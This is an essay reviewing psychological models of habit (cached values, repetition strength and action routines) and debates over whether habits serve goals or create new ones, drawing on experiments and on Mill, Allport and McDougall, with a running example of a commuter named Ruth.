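Suppose that a bun is worth 10 to Ruth, that α is 0.1 in both formulas, and that Q and H both start at zero. On the first evening, Q rises by a tenth of 10, to 1. On the second, it rises by a tenth of the remaining 9, to 1.9. After n evenings on which she turns in and gets a bun:

Q = 10 × (1 − 0.9^n)

H = 1 − 0.9^n

After 50 evenings, Q is about 9.95 and H about 0.995. Ruth then falls ill, and buns become worthless to her. If she plans, she foresees this and stops turning in at once. But the illness has changed neither Q nor H, so if she acts on either of them, she will still turn in on Monday. An ordinary devaluation test therefore cannot distinguish the two models.

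What happens next can tell them apart:

| Ruth's history | Q (cached value) | H (repetition strength) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 evenings with a bun | 9.95 | 0.995 |
| The same, just after the illness | 9.95 | 0.995 |
| Then 20 more visits that are worth nothing to her | 1.2 | 0.999 |
| Or, instead, 20 evenings of driving past | 9.95 | 0.12 |

Twenty worthless visits nearly wipe out the cached value but slightly increase the repetition strength. Driving past leaves the cached value unchanged but weakens the repetition strength. The first formula updates only the value of the action Ruth takes, so she can't learn that turning in has become worthless unless she turns in. The second formula also weakens the actions she doesn't take. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* uses a rule like the second formula, in which each choice moves the strength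 of the chosen action towards 1 and the strength of every alternative towards 0.

The models therefore suggest different ways of breaking a habit. If Ruth's habit is a cached value, she needs to experience the bad result. If it is repetition strength, she needs to repeatedly do something else in the same place. Shenhav says in The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) that if habits depended mainly on value, learning the new value of an outcome should be enough to change them.

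According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, even overtrained rats soon stop pressing if the lever actually delivers the food they have come to dislike. A cached value could explain this. If a bun were now worth −10 to Ruth, Q would fall below zero after seven visits. On the repetition model, H would keep rising, so her goal-directed system would have to stop her. But rats with damage to the brain network that supports goal-directed control tend to keep pressing, even for food they refuse to eat. This favours the repetition model, because a cached value should have fallen even with that network damaged.

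But the damage may also have affected the cached values. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that model-based and model-free learning seem to use largely the same brain circuits, and that goal-directed action depends on most of these circuits. They suggest that both belong to a single goal-directed system, since both choose actions for their expected reward, and that habits are separate from that system.

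### How deliberate choices train a habit

Repetition strength alone cannot teach a person which action is better. If Ruth started with no preference between two roads and only repetition guided her, she would have no way of finding out which was faster. Miller and colleagues reply that the habit system learns from every action a person takes, including those she chooses for a reason. If Ruth's goal-directed system keeps choosing the same action in the same situation, the habit system comes to favour that action too.

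Suppose Ruth thinks about the traffic every evening and takes the bridge eight times out of ten. On average, a is 0.8 for the bridge and 0.2 for the ring road, so the two repetition strengths settle around those figures. She now has a habit that favours the bridge, which is usually the right choice, but the habit stores only how often she took each route, not the traffic conditions that led her to choose it. An AI model trained only on answers can similarly learn conclusions without the reasons for them.

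In one of Miller and colleagues' simulations, action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was. After 1,000 trials, the experimenters swapped the reward rates. The simulated goal-directed system soon learned that B was better, but the habit system kept favouring A until long afterwards, when B had become the more consistently chosen action.

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, looked for this kind of learning in people. Participants saw a picture, pressed one of three keys, and found out whether it was the right key for that picture. They had to learn between two and six pictures at a time and saw each one 10 to 15 times. They could keep the answers for two pictures in working memory but not for six, so with six they also had to rely on a slower kind of learning, which most researchers had assumed was the learning of cached values.

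Each picture had two wrong keys, which made it possible to check that assumption. Suppose someone learning cached values has pressed one wrong key three times for a picture and the other only once. Her next mistake should more often be the second key, because the first has failed more often. When participants had few pictures to learn, their mistakes fitted this pattern. In four of the five datasets with sets of six pictures, however, past failures made no detectable difference to which wrong key people pressed. In two datasets, the mistakes people made late in learning a large set tended to be ones they had already made more often.

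Collins analysed seven datasets with 594 people, including children and people with schizophrenia. The model that fitted best combined working memory with a slow association between picture and key, which grew stronger with each press whether the key was right or wrong. Working memory trains this association in three steps:

1. A participant remembers which key worked for a picture and presses it again.
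2. Each press strengthens the association between the picture and that key.
3. When her memory fails, the association still favours the right key, because that is the one she has pressed most.

Collins also simulated a simpler game with two options, one of which gave a reward more often. The association alone did no better than chance. When working memory had half the influence over the choices, the association came to favour the better option, and its choices looked much like those of a program that learns from reward. Researchers could therefore mistake one kind of learning for the other in many simple experiments.

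The result held in a version of the task where the feedback was sometimes misleading. Collins found that a model that also included reward learning fitted the data less well but could still reproduce the pattern of mistakes, and she does not rule out that reward learning matters in other tasks. Each set of pictures also took only a few minutes to learn. The experiment is good evidence that people quickly form associations that don't depend on outcomes, but weaker evidence that a habit built over many years consists of the same kind of association.

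### A dopamine signal for repetition

The bracketed part of each formula is a prediction error. The difference r − Q is how much better the result was than expected. Miller and colleagues say the strongest evidence for model-free learning in the brain has come from dopamine neurons, some of which fire in a pattern resembling this difference. The difference a − H is how far the person's action departed from what she usually does. For Ruth, it is 1 on the first evening and about 0.005 after the fiftieth.

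Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a signal like a − H in mice. The mice heard a burst of tones and went to a port on the left or the right for a reward, depending on whether most of the tones were high or low. The researchers measured dopamine at the back of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Dopamine there rose when a mouse moved towards one side, and it behaved as an action prediction error should:

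- It shrank as the mice learned the task.
- It was smaller when a mouse made the same choice as it had the last time it heard that sound.
- It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, so that the mouse was making a familiar movement in a new situation.
- It did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

The researchers then artificially triggered dopamine release while mice were making a choice. This did not affect the choice under way, but over the session the mice became more likely to choose the same side when they heard similar sounds. They did not seek out places where they received the stimulation, so it probably did not act as a reward. This experiment is stronger evidence than a model that fits people's choices well, because the researchers changed the signal and the behaviour changed as a result.

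Mice also seem to shift control from a system that learns from reward to one that learns from repetition. Switching off neurons at the back of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but the effect grew steadily once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time. In a computer model of the task, the reward system could learn alone but the repetition system could not, and the two together learned faster than the reward system alone.

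In this model, a model-free learner, which does not look ahead, trains the habit, so a habit need not start with reasoning. Repetition can preserve an action whether a person first reasoned her way to it or learned by trial and error that it brings reward. Greenstreet and colleagues argue that the resulting habit indirectly stores the action's long-term value, since the animal originally repeated the action in pursuit of reward. But the stored tendency would not change just because the reward stopped being worth having. Researchers could check this directly with a devaluation test on mice with and without the signal.

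### Repetition under time pressure

In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026), Wagner, Frölich and colleagues tested the effect of repetition in 60 people. Targets appeared in four positions on a screen, and participants had 600 milliseconds to press the matching key. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a repeating sequence of twelve positions, but nobody told the participants about it. On 15% of trials, two targets appeared at once and participants could choose between them. One position gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and participants knew which positions were better. The next key in the sequence was sometimes the better choice and sometimes the worse one.

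The researchers modelled the habit by counting how often a participant had pressed each key after a given pair of keys. If she had pressed the first key and then the third 100 times, and followed them with the fourth key 90 times, her tendency to press the fourth key after that pair would be 0.9. Models in which the habit's strength depended on the number of repetitions explained people's choices better than models in which it was constant. Participants used the habit when it led to the better position and suppressed it when it led to the worse one, even with so little time to respond.

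Wagner and colleagues calculated the goal-directed part of their model with the formula Q ← Q + α(r − Q), which Daw, Niv and Dayan had used for habit. That fits the proposal by Miller and colleagues that cached values belong on the goal-directed side. It also shows that we can learn little about what people are doing from the label "habitual" in a computer model.

Two other studies separate repetition from reward. In one task, Nebe and colleagues varied how often people chose an option independently of its value, and in another they gave no external reward. People who had chosen something more often in training showed a stronger habit when tested, and the researchers suggest that habits may form without external reward. In *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people to steer a character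 around a grid and collect a target number of points in four moves. A model that combined reward seeking with a tendency to repeat earlier sequences of moves explained their choices best. This shows that repetition can influence people even while they are planning for a target that keeps changing, although the study did not test habit formation.

### Routines that run as a whole

The third model treats a habit as a sequence of actions that a person starts as a unit. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, give the example of someone choosing between a restaurant on her side of the road and one on the other side. If she chooses the second, her goal-directed system starts a routine of walking to the crossing, looking left and crossing. She does not evaluate each step during the routine, so in a country where traffic comes from the other direction, she may look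 the wrong way, even though she has a good reason to cross and wants to do so safely. When the routine ends, she goes back to making decisions, such as what to order.

Dezfouli and Balleine tested the model with 15 people, using a game whose results other researchers had treated as evidence for cached values. A player first pressed one of two keys, which brought up one of two slot machines. The left key, for example, might bring up a green machine 70% of the time and a yellow one 30% of the time, with the odds reversed for the right key. The player then pressed a key on the machine and either won money or did not.

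Suppose a player presses left, gets the yellow machine against the odds, then presses right and wins. If she is planning, she should start with right next time, because that usually leads to yellow. If she is using cached values, she should start with left again, because it just led to a win. People show a mixture of the two patterns. But a player might also start with left again because she has stored "left, then right" as a single routine, and that routine just led to a win.

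If so, she should repeat the second press as well as the first, even when a different machine comes up. Dezfouli and Balleine found that after a win, players who repeated their first press also tended to repeat the second, although the win had come from the other machine. Cached values for single presses do not predict this, because each machine has its own values.

Morris and Cushman then asked whether routines could explain all the evidence for cached values. They could only if a player who had completed a routine noticed that she won but not which machine paid out. The researchers therefore changed the rewards to points between −5 and 5 and gave each possible ending its own screen, which stayed visible for several seconds. With these changes, simulated planners that used routines no longer behaved as if they had cached values. The 96 people in the experiment still did, and they also showed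 signs of using routines.

Their second experiment, with 197 people, was a more direct test. Whichever key players pressed first, they had a 20% chance of reaching a red screen with a single payoff. A good result there gave no information about which first key was better, as the instructions emphasized. People were still more likely to repeat their first key after a good result on the red screen than after a bad one. Repetition strength cannot explain this difference because it rises equally after both results, and neither can planning if the player has understood the game. But people did seem to plan which routines to use, since signs of routines appeared after ordinary trials and not after trials that ended on the red screen.

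A player who misunderstood the game might plan badly and so appear not to be planning. Partly for this kind of reason, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* calls on researchers to re-examine common assumptions about the two kinds of learning. Morris and Cushman reduced the problem by excluding 84 people who later said they had not believed one of two key facts about the red screen. The result after these exclusions is good evidence that people use cached values.

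Morris and Cushman's result is much weaker evidence that habits consist of cached values, a question they deliberately leave open. They measured the effect of a reward received seconds earlier, whereas habits usually build up slowly. Nebe and colleagues add that earlier studies found little or no association between model-free choices in games of this kind and persisting with an action after its reward has lost value. People also plan more with practice at such games, though they would be expected to plan less if the games measured habit.

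### What becomes of the goal

If Ruth's habit is a cached value, that value is out of date. She stored it when she turned in because she wanted buns, and it did not change when her goal did. The old telephone number in her compiled rule for ringing Mary was also out of date, but that was a fact, whereas the cached value is an estimate of how good an action is. On this model, an observer can also infer something about a person's past from a habit, because she would not have stored a high value for an action unless it had once brought her something she wanted.

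An observer could not infer even that much from repetition strength, because a habit stored this way contains no valuation, old or new. If Ruth's employer had made her stop at a security gate every day for years, she might still slow down there after the gate was gone, though she never wanted to stop and got nothing out of it. When a habit does match her old goals, it is because she chose the action for those goals while she was learning it.

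On the sequence model, Ruth may be using a fixed routine to pursue a goal she still has. Suppose her routine is to leave work, cross the bridge, stop at the petrol station, buy a bun and drive home. She starts it because she wants to get home. The bun comes in the middle, and Dezfouli and Balleine hold that changing the value of something inside a sequence does not affect how a person evaluates the whole. So she may stop for the bun even when she doesn't want it, because she still wants to get home. But if her house is full of builders and she would rather stay at work, on this model she would not start the routine at all.

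The sequence model is less able to explain the overtrained rat, whose routine of pressing the lever and going to the food tray leads only to unwanted food. If a goal-directed process starts that routine, it is unclear why. Dezfouli and Balleine could say that the rat evaluates the routine as a unit and has not yet revised the routine's value. But the rat would then be relying on an old value for the whole routine, which is close to a cached value for a longer action.

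The three models are compatible, since a person might start a routine for a reason and have learned its steps by repetition. The evidence for repetition is the most directly relevant to well-practised behaviour, while cached values may guide choices more when rewards keep changing. Ruth does not gain a new final goal under any of the models, because a high Q is a prediction of reward, a high H is a tendency to act, and a routine serves the purpose she started it for.

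## Whether habits serve goals or choose them

A cached value, a repetition strength or a fixed routine could each make Ruth turn in at the petrol station when she no longer wants a bun. Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020), in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, think she would still be pursuing some goal, perhaps one she has not noticed. If they are right, claim (a) is never strictly true, because actions that seem to have stopped responding to a person's goals still respond to at least one of them.

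### A goal behind every habit

Kruglanski and Szumowska argue from three premises:

1. People adjust habitual behaviour when its goal loses value or becomes harder to reach.
2. They adjust more slowly than they would with newer behaviour, but probably only because they pay little attention to the results of a routine.
3. When a habit outlasts its original goal, it has probably become attached to a different one.

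They conclude that psychologists have no need to suppose that any behaviour is purposeless.

The experiments in which people stopped pressing for snacks or coins they no longer wanted support the first premise well. The third is more contentious. Kruglanski and Szumowska apply similar reasoning to driving mistakes, which they treat as conflicts between two goals. On their account, when Ruth sets out for the swimming pool but turns towards the office, getting into the car has activated her goal of going to work, which has overridden her goal of swimming. The science blogger Neuroskeptic (2020), in *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?*, finds this explanation elegant but doubts that its predictions differ from those of the usual account.

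In Ruth's case it does, because she should look for a way round roadworks only if her goal is to reach the office. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) discusses a similar example from Kruglanski and Szumowska. A professor heads for the entrance he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. When he realizes his mistake, he walks to another door. If he had wanted to use the old entrance, he might have looked for a way past the builders. Kruglanski and Szumowska could reply that he gave up that goal once he saw he couldn't achieve it, as their first premise predicts. A fairer test would be to leave him an awkward way through to the old entrance and see whether he took it.

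### Habits that run without goals

Wood and colleagues argue that repeating a rewarded action in the same setting links the action to the setting. The setting then brings the action to mind without activating any goal, and people tend to do what comes to mind unless they have the time and motivation to stop themselves. A habit can still fit a person's goals. Someone who always fastens her seatbelt is safer for it, but she can reach for the belt without thinking of safety, even unconsciously.

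In one experiment, frequent runners recognized the words "running" and "jogging" faster after subliminally seeing the names of places where they usually ran. Seeing their own reasons for running had no such effect. Only occasional runners responded to the reasons, presumably because they still had to motivate themselves.

Wood and colleagues also argue that if goals drove habits, anything that made it harder to pursue goals should weaken habits too. In another study, people tired themselves by using their non-dominant hand for everyday tasks such as answering the phone. On those days they acted on their habits more, including habits that worked against their goals. Kruglanski and Szumowska can explain this with their second premise, since tired people probably pay less attention to results. Findings about Facebook are harder for them to explain. Occasional users posted more when they received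 more likes, but frequent users did not. When Facebook changed its layout in 2008, frequent users posted less and occasional users posted more. If frequent users were posting for some other reward, it is not obvious why a new layout should have made them post less.

Wood and colleagues object mainly that nobody could refute the claim that every habit has a goal. Whenever an experimenter rules out one goal, a defender can suggest another. The researchers also argue that people explain behaviour by goals too readily. They asked coffee drinkers how far habit and tiredness each accounted for their drinking. The drinkers then reported eight times a day for a week how tired they were, where they were and whether they were drinking coffee. Habit and tiredness had effects of similar size, but the drinkers had attributed much more of their drinking to tiredness. So Ruth's sense that she must have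 had a reason for turning in at the petrol station is weak evidence that she had one.

### Stale popcorn

In the best-known experiment in this dispute, Neal and colleagues (2011) gave filmgoers either fresh or stale popcorn at a cinema. People with weaker habits of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more when it was fresh, while those with strong habits ate the stale popcorn anyway, although they said they disliked it. In a second study, participants watched music videos in a darkened campus meeting room, and even those with strong cinema habits ate more when the popcorn was fresh.

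Neal and colleagues also measured how hungry people were and how much they liked the popcorn, and neither explained the effect of habit. But in *Kicking the habit*, De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues argue that such a test is valid only if it changes the outcome that controls the behaviour. De Houwer has suggested that for regular popcorn eaters, eating popcorn is a valued part of going to the cinema. Wood and colleagues answer that people who valued the stale popcorn would have said they liked it more.

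This answer is not convincing, because someone can want popcorn with a film and still dislike the popcorn she has been given, just as a wedding guest can want to join in the toast and dislike champagne. The meeting room results don't settle the matter either, because both the triggers for a cinema habit and the goal De Houwer proposes, having a night at the cinema, would be missing there.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving each person a tub of stale popcorn and putting a tub of fresh popcorn within equally easy reach. Someone who wants popcorn as part of the outing should switch to the fresh tub, while someone eating out of habit should keep eating the stale popcorn, at least until she notices. Wood and colleagues are right that an appeal to "some goal or other" is untestable, but wanting popcorn as part of the outing is a specific goal that this experiment could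 test.

The two sides also disagree about how to interpret one set of data. In three experiments by De Houwer and colleagues, people learned which key earned points for each picture of a fruit, then were told that the other key would now earn them. They switched keys, which De Houwer and colleagues took as evidence that they had been pursuing points all along. Wood and colleagues reanalysed the response times and found that people were at first about a fifth of a second slower on the items designed to produce habits than on comparison items. The gap closed over the next 36 trials, as if people had to hold back the old response. But Wood and colleagues had pooled two kinds of comparison items, and the gap was larger for one kind than for the other. In *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, De Houwer and colleagues reply that a finer analysis of the same data supports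 the goal-directed account.

There is fairly strong evidence that a setting can trigger a simple response directly, particularly when people under time pressure press the keys they originally learned. The evidence is weaker for long and varied behaviour such as a drive across town, where a familiar setting could well activate a goal. Kruglanski and Szumowska may therefore be right that goals drive some habits, even if goals don't drive all of them.

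### Choosing a goal by habit

*Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (Cushman and Morris, 2015) proposes that people often use habit to choose a goal and planning to reach it. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) explains that this would save effort, because a person has far too many possible goals at any moment to work out the value of each. Instead, she can store a value for each goal in each situation, based on how rewarding it has been to pursue that goal there before.

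Their example is an experienced journalist. Every day he finds out what has happened, talks to his editor, gets interviews and writes a draft. Getting interviews is a good goal every day, so he doesn't need to reconsider it. But he can't repeat yesterday's actions, because reaching a president takes different steps from reaching a political dissident. He therefore saves time by choosing the goal out of habit, but a habit of action would be useless to him.

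Cushman and Morris tested the idea with a game. On each turn, players chose between two of four numbered options. Options 1 and 3 usually led to a blue screen, and options 2 and 4 usually led to a red one, so a player's choice revealed which colour she was aiming for. Each option also had the same small chance of leading to a green screen instead.

The critical turns were those that ended on green. Suppose a player chooses option 1, aiming for blue, but lands on green and wins money. On her next turn she has to choose between options 3 and 4. The win should affect her choice only if she has stored a value for the goal of reaching blue:

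| What guides the player | Effect of the win on option 1 | Effect of the win on option 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | None, since every option is equally likely to lead to green | None |
| A cached value for each option | More likely to choose it | None, since she didn't choose it |
| A cached value for each goal | More likely to choose it | More likely to choose it, since it also leads to blue |

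In several experiments, players' later choices matched the last row. A reward on green made them more likely to choose a different option that shared the goal they had been aiming for. That option had not produced the reward, so they can't simply have been repeating a rewarded action.

The result could also arise if players thought of options 1 and 3 as a pair, "the blue ones", and became fonder of the pair without storing any value for the blue screen as a goal. Players had also received the rewards just moments earlier, and the goals were coloured screens that mattered only because they could lead to money. The experiments are good evidence that a reward can make people favour a goal for no good reason, but they do not show how strong this tendency becomes over years.

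### An ingenious route to a worthless prize

Suppose Ruth's petrol station stamps a card whenever she buys fuel, and ten stamps earn a free car wash. For years she has made sure to fill the card by the end of each month. Her employer has started washing staff cars for free, so she no longer has any use for the prize. On the last day of the month, she gets into her car and sees that the card has seven stamps.

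In the past, filling the card has been worth about 8 to her on days like this, and visiting her sister about 6. If she worked out what each was worth today, she would find that filling the card was worth 0, and she would visit her sister. But she relies on the stored values, so she sets out to fill the card.

From then on, she plans carefully. The local station is closed, so she chooses a branch across the river. She works out that she can get three stamps by buying fuel in three small amounts, and she takes the ring road because there is a queue for the bridge. If the branch had run out of cards, she would have phoned another. These actions are all goal-directed, and by evening they have earned her a free car wash that she doesn't need.

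An experimenter who tested only her choice of route would find no sign of habit. To detect the habit, he would have to make the car wash worthless, as her employer has done, and see whether she still adopted the goal of earning one.

### Which options come to mind

Ruth might have done better if she had stopped to compare her options, but she could have compared only the ones she thought of. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues report nine experiments on how people think of some options and not others. They propose that a few options come to mind because they were valuable in the past, and that people then judge those few by their value in the present situation.

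A simulation illustrates why this division of labour makes sense. A person might have 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time, and need one unit to work out what an action is worth today and 25 to carry it out. If she evaluates every action, she has time to take the best one only once. If she relies only on past value, she can act 41 times, but often badly. As long as past value was an imperfect guide to present value, the simulated people earned most when they used it to shortlist between two and twelve actions and evaluated only those. Real people in the experiments typically reported considering two to four.

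In the first experiment, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. Then they listed every dish that had crossed their minds and rated how much they liked each one in general and how well it suited the situation. Of the dishes they thought of, 66% scored above the middle of the scale for general liking, but only 49% did for suitability. Of the dishes they chose, 85% scored above the middle for suitability, and general liking had no significant effect on the choice.

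When 105 other people also rated how often they ate each dish, general liking was almost three times as strong a predictor of which dishes came to mind as frequency was. Reward may therefore matter more than repetition for what people think of doing, although repetition seems to matter more in some of the evidence on habitual key presses. However, liking ratings only roughly measure cached values, and people may have forgotten some of the dishes they considered.

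Further experiments avoided the first problem by assigning the values at random. Participants learned that each month of the year was worth between 1 and 12 points, and earned money by repeatedly choosing whichever of two months was worth more. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The best answer is May. The experimenters told them that the earlier points were now irrelevant. Even so, the odds that a month came to mind were about 40% higher if it had been worth 12 points than if it had been worth 1, and about 25% higher in a preregistered repeat. The points had no detectable effect on which month people chose from those they had thought of. A related experiment found no clear effect of how often people had chosen a month before.

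The effect is small, and it disappeared when people lost points for the months instead of earning them. But the experiments suggest that a habit can influence someone who believes she has thought carefully, by limiting the options she considers. On a free Saturday, habit may bring only the office and the pool to Ruth's mind. She may then weigh the two and choose the pool for good reasons, without ever thinking of the botanical garden, which she would have liked more.

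### Sticking with a chosen goal

People can also pursue a goal single-mindedly because they have deliberately committed to it. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) reviews evidence that simply choosing a goal makes people reluctant to give it up. In one study, adults and children chose between two goals and learned what each would cost either before or after choosing. Those who learned the costs afterwards tended to stay with their first choice, even though they had not yet spent any effort or money on it.

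Holton and colleagues think this stubbornness is often sensible. A person who has decided to cook lasagne can stop thinking about other recipes and look for the ingredients. She is less likely to give in when she passes a takeaway, and her housemate can safely buy the pasta on the way home. If her usual shop is out of an ingredient, she may drive to another before considering a curry. Commitment can also keep her working towards a goal whose benefits are distant or hard to picture, because progress itself becomes satisfying.

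Such a person may look just like Ruth with her stamps, since both plan flexibly and ignore alternatives. But the cook compared her options before committing to one, whereas Ruth took up her goal because it had been rewarding before. Commitment can also appear after a single choice, without any history of reward. An experimenter could therefore tell the two apart by offering a goal that is new to the person, since she can become committed to it as soon as she chooses it but can't yet choose it out of habit.

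Ruth can also take up a goal by habit and then commit to it. In an experiment that Holton and colleagues describe, people worked towards a chosen goal while its value and the values of the alternatives kept changing. They increasingly ignored improvements in the alternatives but continued to respond when their own goal lost value. If Ruth heard about the free car washes halfway to the branch, she might well turn back, but an invitation from her sister would be less likely to change her mind. However, Holton and colleagues suggest that people may monitor a goal by their rate of progress. Ruth is progressing very well, so she may carry on until she has all ten stamps.

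### What a person would endorse

Claim (b) can be true of Ruth even if her values have not changed. If someone asked her on the ring road whether a car wash was worth the afternoon, she would probably say no and turn round. The experiments on dinner and months support this, because past value influenced what people thought of but had little or no detectable effect on how they judged it. They still chose dinners that suited the imaginary surgery and months with letters late in the alphabet. Habit can change which goals a person pursues without changing which goals she would endorse if she compared them with the relevant facts in mind.

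However, asking Ruth to reflect may not reveal what she would endorse, because habit also influences which options come to mind. If she reviews her Saturday and compares only the office and the pool, she will approve of having gone to the pool. To find out whether she would have preferred the botanical garden, someone has to mention it.

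## How means become ends

Ruth drove across town to earn a free car wash she had no use for, and she would have admitted this if asked. Claim (c) is about people who would answer differently, and the miser is the classic example. They still want something even though they know it no longer leads to anything else they want.

### Mill on money and virtue

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), tries to prove that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, but he grants that some people desire money or virtue for its own sake. At first, he says, money is no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and people want it only for what it buys. But because money helps them satisfy so many other wishes, they come to associate it with that satisfaction and then to desire money itself. Mill notes that people often want to possess money more than to use it, and that this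 desire can keep growing while their desires for the things it buys fade. Similarly, a person may at first do right because it brings her pleasure or spares her pain, and later love virtue for itself.

Mill reconciles this with his theory by saying that money has become part of the miser's happiness. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*, the philosopher G. E. Moore finds a "naked and glaring contradiction" between Mill's admission that people desire money for itself and his claim that they desire only pleasure. If the miser wants the pleasure of owning money, then money is still a means. As with Ruth's Saturday drive by the river, it would help to know whether the miser would give up his gold for something equally pleasant.

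According to Mill, a person at first wills something because she desires it, but her will can later continue by habit, independently of the desire. She may then act before she is aware of it, or knowingly act against her considered preference, as people do with harmful indulgences. Habit can also carry out her settled intentions, as when a person of firm virtue does right without thinking of any pleasure in it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness, desire and will* explains that this allows Mill to recognize conscientious action that comes only from a habit of willing, not from any inclination.

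So Mill describes two processes. Association gives people new things to want, which is claim (c), and habit keeps them pursuing things they no longer want, which is closer to claim (a). He blurs the two when he says of habitual purposes that "we often desire it only because we will it". That would make habit a source of new desires, but he does not explain how.

### Allport's sailor

In *Dynamic Psychology* (1918), the psychologist Robert Woodworth argued that "mechanisms", the activities people learn in order to satisfy a drive, can become drives themselves. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, made this the basis of a theory of personality. He argued against psychologists who traced every adult motive to a few instincts or to the wishes of infancy. On his view, an adult's motive grows out of an earlier one but no longer depends on it, just as a tree no longer depends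 on its seed. Tarabay and Teunisse (2020) quote his 1961 definition, which requires the tension behind the new motive to differ in kind from that behind the old one.

One of Allport's examples is a man who went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker, but he still craves the sea, and the craving may even have grown. This sounds more like wanting than like habit, because little in a bank could trigger a sailor's habits. But Allport used the sailor as an illustration and did not study him. A real banker with this craving might miss his shipmates, his youth or life away from an office, in which case the sea would still be a means to something else.

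Another example is a workman who cannot bring himself to do a careless job, even when doing it well costs him money. Money is evidently not his motive, but he might be protecting his self-respect, or he might have learned only one way to finish a joint. He should be willing to take up an unfamiliar method that gives a better result if he wants good work for its own sake, but not if he is acting from habit.

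Allport's most convincing example is a mother who did not want her child. At first she looks after him because she fears the law and the neighbours. She comes to love him, and she stands by him even if he becomes a criminal and the neighbours blame her for indulging him. Her love can't be a habit of action, since it will lead her to do things for him that she has never done before. It is less clear what produced her love. Allport credits "the practice of devotion", but she also got to know her son over the same years, and that could explain it too. Or her parental instinct may just have developed late, as Allport's opponents would say.

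Allport also cites experiments in which rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it when they were full, and rats that had learned a long path to food kept using it for a time after they had learned a shorter one. He regards these rats as counterparts of the sailor. But like the lever pressing of overtrained rats, their behaviour supports claim (a) at most.

The examples make it plausible that people acquire new final goals, but they show little about the cause. Allport's workman and mother have had years of other experience as well as a great deal of practice, so the practice may not be the cause.

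### McDougall's objection

McDougall (1920), in *Motives in the Light of Recent Discussion*, had already raised an objection to Woodworth, which Allport sets out and takes seriously:

1. If practice turns a means into a motive, then the more a person practises something, the more strongly it should drive her.
2. Adults have practised walking, speaking and dressing more than almost anything else.
3. So they should have powerful urges to walk, speak and dress for their own sake.
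4. They have no such urges. They walk to get somewhere and dress to keep warm or look respectable.

William McDougall believed that only instincts could supply the force behind behaviour. He still argued this in 1924 in *Can Sociology and Social Psychology Dispense with Instincts?*, where he quotes an opponent's claim that "all habits are demands for certain kinds of activity".

A defender of Woodworth could say that people do have an urge to walk but don't notice it because they satisfy it all day. Someone with a broken leg does long to walk, but much of what she wants is to reach the kitchen without asking for help. Similarly, people who type for a living rarely miss typing on holiday.

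Allport concedes that the objection defeats Woodworth's formula as it stands. He replies that a skill motivates a person only while she is still acquiring it. While learning to walk, a child walks for the sake of walking. A new driver has an unmistakable urge to master the car, but once she has, she drives only when she has some other reason to. Allport compares this with experiments on interrupted tasks, in which people went back to an unfinished task even when someone tried to prevent them. He thinks interests such as art and science last because nobody ever finishes perfecting them.

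For example, Ruth might have offered to drive a friend to the airport just for the practice in her first month with a licence, but a year later she would rather the friend took the train.

If Allport is right, practice can give a person a new goal while she is still noticing her mistakes and trying to correct them, but that goal tends to fade as the skill becomes automatic. So even Allport, the psychologist most famous for arguing that means become ends, denied that this generally happens through automatization. He allowed exceptions in a footnote, such as people who like going for walks or talking for the sake of talking.

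Allport's reply explains skills better than his other examples. The sailor was presumably competent before he became a banker, and he misses the sea, not learning to tie knots. The reply is also hard to test, because whenever an interest lasts, one can say that the person still had something to perfect.

Regardless of the reply, McDougall's examples show that a lifetime of automatic practice is not enough to make people want an activity for its own sake. Automaticity might still help, because a pianist who no longer has to think about her fingers is free to enjoy the music.

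### Other ways a means can gain value

At least four other processes could explain why someone comes to value a means.

In conditioned reinforcement, the mechanism closest to Mill's association, something that regularly precedes a reward becomes rewarding itself. The value Ruth stored for turning in at the petrol station works in a similar way. In *Economic Decision-Making in Parrots*, parrots chose between food they could eat immediately and a token they could exchange for better food. Every bird preferred a token worth a piece of walnut to a sunflower seed, and 19 of the 31 reliably chose a token worth a sunflower seed over dry corn.

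But a parrot that takes a token to get a walnut is treating the token as a means. To support claim (c), the birds would have to keep choosing tokens after learning that nobody would exchange them any more. Conditioned responses usually fade when the reward stops. As Allport notes, a dog stops salivating at a bell if food never follows it. Conditioning could therefore better explain a miser whose money still buys things than a sailor who no longer needs the sea. It also requires repeated pairing with a reward, not automatic performance, so Ruth could come to love the sight of an envelope that usually contains a refund, without having practised anything.

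People may also come to like what they do well. Allport cites studies in which ability and interest went together, and describes a student who takes a course because it is compulsory and remains absorbed in the subject for life. But people may also become good at things because they already liked them. According to a review of *Dynamic Psychology*, Woodworth himself thought that a native gift includes "a specific interest", which would mean the interest was there before the practice. Even if competence causes liking, a person becomes competent long before the skill becomes automatic, so Ruth may be proudest of her parallel parking while it still takes all her attention.

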